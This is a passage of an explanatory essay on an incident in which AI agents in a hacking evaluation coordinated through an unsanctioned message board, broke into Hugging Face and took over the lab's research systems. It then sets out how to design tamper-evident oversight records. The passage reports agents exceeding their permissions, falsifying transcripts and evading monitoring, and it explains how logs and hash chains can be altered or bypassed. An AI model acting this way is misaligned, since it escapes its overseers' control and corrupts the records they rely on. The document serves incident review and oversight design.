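It is unclear whether the leaders would have refused to restart if they had known about the messages. Mowshowitz thinks the failure to pass on this knowledge was the worst of all, because closing one hole does little about agents that have learned to share new ones. That is a strong argument, and OpenAI itself writes that the research model behind most of the intrusion had trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. But even if the leaders had known about the messages in early July, they might have thought that rebuilding Artifactory was enough. Their briefing and any discussion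 of conditions for the restart would be much better evidence than a guess made after the intrusion.

### The alerts of 27 June and 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's cybersecurity tool raised the alert that finally led responders to stop the agents. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents took over more of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says the stop came shortly after staff investigated the alert, which could be true if nobody opened it until the afternoon. A record of when someone acknowledged the alert would show how much of the delay was waiting and how much was investigation.

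On both 27 June and 19 July, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym. In June they advised letting the run continue, but in July they stopped it. Comparing the two alerts and their tickets could help a reviewer understand why. If the July alert had a higher severity, the tool's settings may explain the difference. If the two alerts looked much the same, the more likely explanation is who was on duty or what had happened in between, including the takeover that staff had found on 5 July.

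OpenAI established the connection with Hugging Face by talking to the company. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again. Willison (2026) recounts from a talk by OpenAI, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

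The public record shows no alert to staff between 8 and 18 July, while the agents were breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the intrusion.

This estimate is probably too favourable as a guide to future incidents, because OpenAI had used lessons from this one to make the monitors better at spotting such behaviour. An earlier page would also have helped only if its recipients had stopped the run, and an alert on 27 June had not been enough to make that happen.

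### What OpenAI listed and what it changed

OpenAI's report ends with a dated list of key technical events from 20 April to 20 July. The list leaves out the observation in late May, the alert of 27 June and the restart on 7 July. Its focus on technical events doesn't seem to explain these omissions, because it includes staff opening the security incident on 5 July, rebuilding Artifactory and stopping the runs on 19 July. The staff actions it includes are those that addressed the problem. A reader using the list as an index to the incident would miss the decisions that most need explaining.

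Just before the list, OpenAI sets out how it is changing its incident response:

- severity levels that determine when staff must escalate, with unauthorised coordination between agents among the triggers
- a procedure for passing on what monitors or employees notice
- a clearer list of the teams that must take part
- rules on who may pause a run, isolate systems or approve a restart

These changes would address most of the possible failures in May, June and July, but OpenAI has not published the evidence that would show which failures occurred. If staff already had clear authority to pause a run on 27 June but thought the messages were harmless, new rules on who may do so would have made no difference that day.

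The most concrete change is to how responders handle the most severe alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors. They are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff apparently needed a reason to stop. The change is an improvement, but its effect depends on how responders classify alerts like the one in June. The port sweep did happen, but a responder might still have called the alert a false positive because it came from a hacking test.

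### "Could" and "should"

OpenAI judged the early response differently in two texts it published on 26 August. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the same signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

"Could" means only that the signals contained enough information for someone to act, while "should" means that the response fell short of some standard. The blog post goes further, stating that weaknesses in how OpenAI responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Mowshowitz found the gap between the two words alarming. The difference may reflect a disagreement inside the company, a lawyer's caution, or two people drafting separately, but the texts alone can't show which.

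Neither text identifies the standard that staff were expected to follow. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but does not quote what it required in June. If the plan told on-call staff to escalate when agents communicated without permission, then someone did not follow it. If it didn't cover such behaviour, the staff may have followed it correctly and the plan was inadequate. OpenAI is now adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, which suggests that the plan covered such behaviour only to a limited extent.

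The two texts also differ in what they disclose. The blog post describes the observation in late May but omits the alert of 27 June, so anyone reading only the post would not learn that on-call staff had investigated and advised against stopping. Both texts acknowledge hindsight, and readers should allow for it too, because that alert now looks far more important than it may have looked among the week's other alerts.

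OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response. It does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026, and it has not said whether anyone interviewed the June responders. Its outside lawyers and the experts assisting them worked on the response, so if they interviewed staff, legal privilege may keep the notes confidential.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

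Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and a copy of the main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

The investigators' check on whether the records were complete is worth copying. OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit and supplied a selected set of transcripts, which grew to about 285. During the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each one to an agent in the set. They could trace only a minority of those about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the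 investigators back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. In the final test, they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the expanded set.

The same method would work for staff records. An investigator could draw a random sample of alerts from the monitoring tool and check how many led to a ticket, an acknowledgement and a written reason. Without such a test, the investigator could not tell whether OpenAI's few sentences about May and June cover all there was to find or only a small part of it.

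The investigators had to rely heavily on AI because there was so much material. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to run GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. METR reports that the model made errors the investigators did not catch for some time, and that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. According to Semafor, Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for poor AI-generated material. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

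Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so before relying on a log that the AI system can alter, an investigator should check it against a record the system cannot alter. METR found only small tests of falsification but could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors used. The two statements may concern different logs, and neither report reconciles them.

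The investigation adds almost nothing about the staff, because its terms excluded them. The period OpenAI set, 26 June to 13 July, includes the alert of 27 June and the restart, but the seven agreed questions concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or concealed anything, and whether ExploitGym contributed. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July. It did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm it, so publishing the two reports together adds no support for the staff timeline.

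The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mainly about the agents and how OpenAI had assembled the data. Anyone can now read what individual agents wrote to themselves when they discovered the message board, but OpenAI has published nothing that a responder wrote on 27 June.

### The debate over independence

METR announced its report on the forum LessWrong under the title *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, and several commenters objected. One argued that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, since it left out both the earlier activity in training and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The same commenter thought that analysing the transcripts with a model that had taken part in the attack might be fine for now, but would be unacceptable if the models really were scheming together. Another said the investigators should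 have withdrawn or protested publicly once they learned that the agents had begun cooperating before the period they were allowed to study in detail.

Another commenter denied that the report was independent at all. OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, and METR's access to future incidents depends on the company's goodwill. The commenter wanted access like the NTSB's, required by law if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

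METR had answered part of this in the report. It took no payment apart from the computing credits, disclosed the terms, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. It also admitted that it needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. These concerns influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. In the LessWrong discussion, a critic who wanted to know what caused the agents' behaviour was told only that the causes were out of scope.

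METR's admission is unusually frank, and it is a good reason to trust the report's findings about agents more than its generally warm tone towards OpenAI. OpenAI also widened access twice when the investigators showed that their data was incomplete, which a company trying to hide the agents' behaviour would be unlikely to do. But the critics are right about the scope. It limited what the investigators learned about the staff's decisions much more than the power to redact did, because a completely independent team with the same seven questions would have learned just as little about 27 June.

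A review of that day would be much smaller than the one METR took on. It would need the alert, the ticket, the rota, the relevant chat messages and interviews with the people who gave or received the advice. OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three others could allow one of the four evaluators to do this, if the scope covers staff decisions.

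## Designing oversight records that a later review can use

A short note written on 27 June might have shown why OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the ExploitGym run continue. People handling an alert at a weekend rarely write such a note unless they have a form to fill in, so an organisation has to design the form in advance. The legal minimums for logging are not a sufficient template because they don't include what an overseer's screen showed.

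Brandes has a useful way of testing whether a record needs a given piece of information, which is to imagine a record that contains everything else and ask what a reader could no longer do with it. For oversight, a field is worth keeping if an investigator without it would struggle to tell two explanations of a decision apart. These ten fields pass that test:

| Field | Question it answers | What the investigator loses without it |
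|---|---|---|
| Item and its hash | What exactly did the overseer decide on? | Whether the system acted on the version that the overseer approved |
| Saved view | What was on the screen? | Whether the overseer missed something or never had it |
| Interface and model version | Which software produced the screen and the recommendation? | The means to redraw the screen, or to find other decisions with the same fault |
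| Time shown and time decided | How long did the overseer have? | Whether a warning came before the decision or after it |
| Actions taken on screen | What did the overseer open, scroll past or search for? | Signs of doubt, and proof that a document stayed closed |
| Options offered | What could the overseer have chosen? | Whether "approve" was a choice or the only button that worked |
| Authority | Who decided, and what were they allowed to do? | Whether the overseer misjudged the case or could not refuse |
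| Reason | What did the overseer think at the time? | Whether they overlooked a fact or misread it |
| Who else was told | Who knew, and when? | Whether the information reached someone who could do more about it |
| Handover | What did the next shift receive? | Whether an open problem got lost when the shift changed |

If one computer stores a sum as "£14,200" and another stores it as "14200.00", the hashes will differ even though nobody has changed the amount. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) therefore converts every event to a fixed format before hashing it, with set rules for the order of fields, the characters, the timestamps and any attachments.

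A hash can also prevent a mistake. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the software that carries out an action first compares the item's hash with the one in the approval, and does not act if they differ. This check works only if the AI agent has no other way to carry out the action. If the reviewer edits the item, the record stores separate hashes of the original, the edit and the result.

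The interface version affects how an investigator should read the other fields. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. An investigator who did not know about such a redesign might think staff had become hasty or better at the job.

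The list of options should include declining to decide. Many systems record a person who declines the same way as one who runs out of time, according to *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording work that people and AI agents do together. CHAP logs the two as different events. It also logs shift handovers, which might otherwise be messages in a chat channel. The standard is at version 0.2, and its published tests check whether software follows the format, not whether investigators find the records useful.

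### Two completed records

Both of these records are invented. One covers the insurer's refusal of the £14,200 claim. The other comes from an AI company where an agent in a hacking test began checking many of the company's machines for open connections.

| Field | Confirmed refusal | Dismissed alert |
|---|---|---|
| Item and its hash | Refusal letter, £14,200 claim; 9c1e…a7 | "Port sweep from test run 88"; 51fd…0b |
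| Saved view | Claim page with "policy lapsed, refuse"; documents tab closed | Alert page with the source, 340 machines contacted, severity "medium" |
| Interface and model version | Claims screen 8.3; assessment model 2.6 | Alert page 3.1; alert rules of 2 March; agent model, test version 14 |
| Time shown and time decided | 12 March, 14:31:27 and 14:32:07 | 14 March, 02:10:05 and 02:19:40 |
| Actions taken on screen | Scrolled to the bottom; opened no documents | Opened the run's settings; searched for earlier alerts; read two of the agents' messages |
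| Options offered | Confirm; return to queue; ask a supervisor to overturn | Dismiss; pause the run; escalate; decline to decide |
| Authority | Claims handler; cannot overturn a refusal alone | On-call engineer; can pause any run for an hour |
| Reason | "No premium received by the deadline." | "Hacking test, so scanning is expected. Agents are leaving each other notes. Not sure that's allowed." |
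| Who else was told | Nobody | The test's owner, by chat, 02:21 |
| Handover | None | "Ask the owner about the notes. Keep open until answered." Morning engineer accepted at 08:04 |

The record of the refusal saves the investigator a lot of time because it shows that the handler considered whether the customer had paid, that the receipt was behind a closed tab, and that nothing in the saved view gave the handler a reason to open that tab. The insurer should therefore examine the screen first.

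In the case of the alert, the engineer had noticed the messages and could have paused the run, so they most likely misjudged the danger. The handover also gives the company another chance to catch the mistake. OpenAI's leaders apparently lacked this kind of information in July.

Software can fill in the first seven fields by itself. The engineer typed only the last three, which would take perhaps a minute.

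### Saving an image or redrawing the screen

An organisation can save an image of what the overseer saw, or save the data and interface version and recreate the page when needed.

A screenshot is simple, and investigators can view it without the old software. It shows what the page looked like, including a badly placed button or a message covering half the text. But it shows only the part of the page that was visible when it was taken, and investigators can't use it to open the page's other tabs.

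The stored data usually takes less space and is easier to search. Investigators can also open the hidden tab and see what the overseer would have found. However, they need a working copy of the old interface, perhaps years later, and the redrawn page may differ from the original if the window size differs or a font is missing.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested part of the redrawing method on public records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. In all 252,386 cases with a stored item, the replayed item had the same hash as the original, which shows that the data came back intact. They did not test whether a redrawn page looks like the one the reviewer used, and they note that replay cannot recover anything the reviewer saw outside the stored data, such as a colleague's message.

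Images need less storage than many people would expect. Suppose an organisation makes 2,000 decisions a day and saves one 300 kB image for each:

- 2,000 × 300 kB = 600,000 kB, or 600 MB a day
- 600 MB × 365 = 219,000 MB, or about 219 GB a year

A cheap external drive holds several times that. Continuous video needs much more storage. If 50 people make those decisions, and the organisation records their screens for eight hours a day at a modest one megabit per second, each person's recording takes up 3.6 GB a day. All 50 recordings take up 180 GB a day, 300 times as much as the images.

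For decisions that could do serious harm, it makes sense to keep both the image and the data. For routine ones, the organisation could keep the data every time and an image of one decision in twenty, chosen at random. That is 100 images a day, or about 11 GB a year. Comparing these images with redrawn pages would show whether the redrawing works. Privacy is a better reason than storage to save fewer images, since even a full set is cheap to store.

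### When to ask for a written reason

If a reason takes 20 seconds to type, 2,000 of them take about 11 hours of staff time a day. People who have to write that many will also start pasting the same sentence. Organisations do better to ask for a reason in a few situations:

- the action is hard to undo
- the overseer dismisses an alert
- the overseer disagrees with the system, or changes their own first view
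- the software has picked the decision at random

The random cases are easy to leave out, but they matter because without them the form encourages rubber-stamping. If only people who disagree with the AI system have to type, agreeing is the fastest way through the queue.

Asking handlers "What did you check?" is also more useful than asking "Why did you approve this?", which invites them to repeat the recommendation. An investigator can compare what a handler claims to have checked with the actions on screen and see, for example, that a handler who answered "ledger and receipts" opened no documents.

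The software should log when the overseer wrote the reason. One of Brandes's automatic checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. That limit is probably too long for an overseer, since a handler may hear about a complaint within the hour and begin to see the claim differently. Later corrections can also be useful, provided the software adds them as new entries and keeps the original.

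### Recording the overseer's judgement first

If an overseer writes down a reason after the AI's recommendation appears, that reason can't show what the overseer would have thought without it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes this point about software security, where a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how AI advice changed the estimates of pathology experts, who judged the share of tumour cells in tissue images first by themselves and then with the advice. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own. For example, an expert who first said 30% and then saw an AI figure of 50% would end up at roughly 40%. This happened whether the advice was better or worse than the expert's own estimate, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

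To record the overseer's independent view, the software can hide the AI system's recommendation until the overseer has entered a quick verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. It then shows the recommendation, and the overseer makes the final decision. The software saves the initial verdict and rating along with the final decision.

If the record includes a handler's first answer, an investigator can see whether that handler changed their mind. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how much harder this is without a first answer. When the data included people's initial decisions, the researchers counted how often those who disagreed with the AI went on to accept its advice. When it didn't, they had to compare people who received advice with a separate group who did not, which gives a group average and can't show what any one person did.

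The confidence rating is probably worth the extra click. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 trials in which 27 people had first given a different answer from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. The researchers did this analysis after the fact on a small group, so the exact figure means little. Still, a reviewer would ask different questions about a handler who was sure a claim was valid and then refused it than about one who was guessing, because the confident handler may have felt unable to overrule the system.

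The main drawback of first verdicts is the time they take. At 30 seconds each, recording them for 2,000 decisions a day would take nearly 17 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Recording them for one decision in twenty would take 50 minutes a day. Overseers in a hurry may also enter any verdict just to see the recommendation, so someone should check whether first verdicts are right more often than chance.

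The method does not suit every job. An on-call engineer has nothing to judge until an alert arrives, though the software could show the raw activity before the severity rating. Someone who approves an agent's commands has to see each command, but could read it before the agent's explanation of why it is safe.

### Chaining three entries

One way to build a tamper-evident log is to compute each entry's hash from its content together with the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries with invented hashes, which in practice are much longer:

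| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:32:07, claim A, refusal confirmed | none | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 14:33:10, claim B, refusal confirmed | 3fa1 | 7d04 |
| 3 | 14:34:02, claim C, returned to queue | 7d04 | b92e |

Suppose somebody later changes entry 2 to "returned to queue". When an investigator recomputes the entry's hash, they get e518, but entry 3 still contains 7d04, so they know someone has altered the log.

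A person who controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing entry 3 as well. The hash of entry 3 is then no longer b92e, but the new chain is consistent. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still match each other. To detect either change, the organisation has to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside its control, such as a timestamping service. If that service received b92e at six o'clock, no rewritten or shortened log will end in the right hash.

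The outside party receives only a hash, so it learns nothing about the customers. But someone could still rewrite entry 2 at five o'clock, before the hash goes out. Sending hashes more often leaves less time for such changes but adds overhead, so Brömme suggests sending them immediately for high-impact events, such as human approvals and policy exceptions, and in batches for routine messages.

### What an intact log cannot show

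A log can pass all of these checks and still omit events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the invented example of a firm whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's log is signed and chained, and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments to outsiders, but the firm's mail gateway, which a different team runs, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

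Zhao and colleagues also prove that reading the agent's log more carefully would not help. Suppose an auditor reads a log with three approved emails and concludes that a person approved every email the agent sent. If the agent had also sent a fourth email that nobody approved, and left it out of the log, the auditor would see the same log and reach the same conclusion, which would now be wrong. An auditor who wants to avoid this mistake can therefore never confirm from the log alone that every email was approved. Signatures and hashes don't help, because they can only protect entries that were recorded.

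The same argument applies to human oversight. If the insurer's claims system is the only source, a log of 2,000 confirmed refusals cannot show that the system sent no unconfirmed ones. A single refusal letter with no matching confirmation is enough to disprove the claim that a person confirmed every refusal, provided the confirmation log is complete for that period.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied real *harnesses*, the programs that run AI agents and usually write their logs. They made one harness falsify its records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 and adding an invented sentence in the other 14. All 28 records passed the harness's own hash-chain check. A separate log of the traffic between the harness and the model, which the harness could not change, exposed all 28 falsifications.

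Gaps also appear without any interference. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, as released. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the saved records lacked some of the model's actions. The records looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had the separate log.

Reading a record more carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second source. In another part of the study, three people read each record, and a majority of them spotted 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the untouched ones. In a later test, comparing records with the separate log found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. These rates may not apply to a claims office, because the tasks lasted at most seven minutes and the records concerned agents. But the reason for the difference does apply there, since people reading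 a single record have nothing to compare it with.

An independent copy is therefore the best available remedy. Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a *second writer* for each important kind of action and routinely comparing its records with the originals. A second writer is a system that records the same events but is outside the control of the people under review. It could be the company that posts the insurer's letters, the paging service that sends alerts to the engineer, or, for the AI system's inputs and outputs, the model's provider. In one test by Dai and colleagues, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the separate log exactly.

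The remedy is only partial, because two systems are not independent if the same administrator can edit both, and both may miss a decision made over the phone. A second copy also takes up storage. The separate log in *Hearsay* needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and 2.78 times as much in the format the researchers used.

### Objections from staff, customers and lawyers

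Staff may object that a record of every click and pause also shows how hard they work, and the evidence suggests they are right to worry. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. 47% said their organisation used its records to monitor or improve staff performance. One wrote of an "Orwellian feeling", and some described employees becoming depressed or less active.

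The survey's overall results were more favourable. Fifty-eight people said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. Twenty-two had seen employees change their behaviour, often for the better, for example by taking more care over customers' details. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping.

The respondents came from an online panel, and most had five years' experience or less. The 23% is the share of respondents who had seen resistance, not the share of employees who resist. The survey shows that records can change behaviour in both directions, but not how often an oversight record would do so.

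Being observed may also change people's decisions. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants concerned about their image rejected AI recommendations in favour of their own worse judgements. If handlers know that managers count their overrides, some may overrule a correct recommendation to look independent.

Organisations can meet part of the objection by recording only decisions rather than the whole working day. They can also promise in writing not to use the records for pay or individual targets, store names separately from the other data, and log who opens a record. They still need to use the records in some way, because override rates are one of the few ways to find out whether oversight works. A reasonable compromise is to report those rates by team and make names available only to a review.

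Screen images can expose private information. An image of a claim page may contain a customer's name, address and bank details, and an image of the whole desktop may also show a colleague's private message. The software should therefore capture only the window in which the overseer makes the decision. It can store the customer's documents once, under tight access rules, and put only their hashes in the chained log. The organisation can then delete a document when the law requires it without breaking the chain, although investigators will no longer be able to read it. Short items such as policy numbers need a secret random value added before hashing, because otherwise anyone with the hash could work out the number by trying every possible one.

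Different people also need to see different parts of a record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that auditors see policy versions and overrides, while a person affected by an action sees only that action, the claimed basis for it, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy. Removing too much from a record can also do harm. Chappidi and colleagues mention a police face recognition system that, to protect privacy, deleted images of people it did not recognise. This made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

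Lawyers may rightly warn that detailed records will help the other side in court. A saved view showing the receipt behind a closed tab, for example, would be excellent evidence for the customer. But missing records carry risks too, as Tesla found when the plaintiffs' specialist recovered data that the company said it did not have. A detailed record can also clear a company or an employee. The best protection is to set a retention period in advance and follow it, except where a legal hold applies, so that nobody has to decide what to delete after a complaint arrives. A company that keeps good records still has to accept some legal exposure.

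The hardest objection to answer is that people will write records to look good. One of Chappidi's respondents described bulk edits made before an audit. A hash chain would expose those edits, but not a handler who types "all documents checked" without opening any, because that entry was false from the start. Longer forms may make this worse because, as Brandes points out, a format that requires more explicit statements gives people more to falsify. It is therefore better to require few words and check them against the handler's actions on screen, although someone who opened every document but took in nothing will still pass.

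### A drill with 30 past decisions

An organisation can find out whether its records work before it has an incident to review.

1. Pick 30 past decisions at random from the whole retention period. Draw them from a list that the decision log did not produce, such as the letters posted.
2. Give the records to people who had no part in the decisions, and don't let them ask the overseers.
3. Have them reconstruct each screen, put the events in order, and state what the overseer could have done and what reason they gave.
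4. Compare the result with any saved image they did not use, or with what the overseer remembers.
5. Count a failure if they could not reconstruct the decision or got an important part wrong, and write down which field was to blame.

A drill that reconstructs 30 decisions at 20 minutes each takes about ten hours. If reviewers succeed with all 30, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 10%. If reviewers could not reconstruct 10% of all decisions, the chance of finding no failures among 30 would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. An organisation that makes 2,000 decisions a day could therefore still have nearly 200 a day that reviewers could not reconstruct.

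Failures are more informative. Three failures in 30 are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%, but if all three came from the same version of the screen, the organisation knows what to repair. It should repeat the drill whenever it changes the interface, since a redesign can easily break the software that saves the view.

Zhao and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, a harder test of their method. They would plant known violations, delete some of the records, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict, including "undecidable" when the evidence is missing. A company could add this to the drill by removing a few records from the reviewers' copies without telling them which. Reviewers who still report a complete reconstruction are guessing, and would probably guess after a real incident too.
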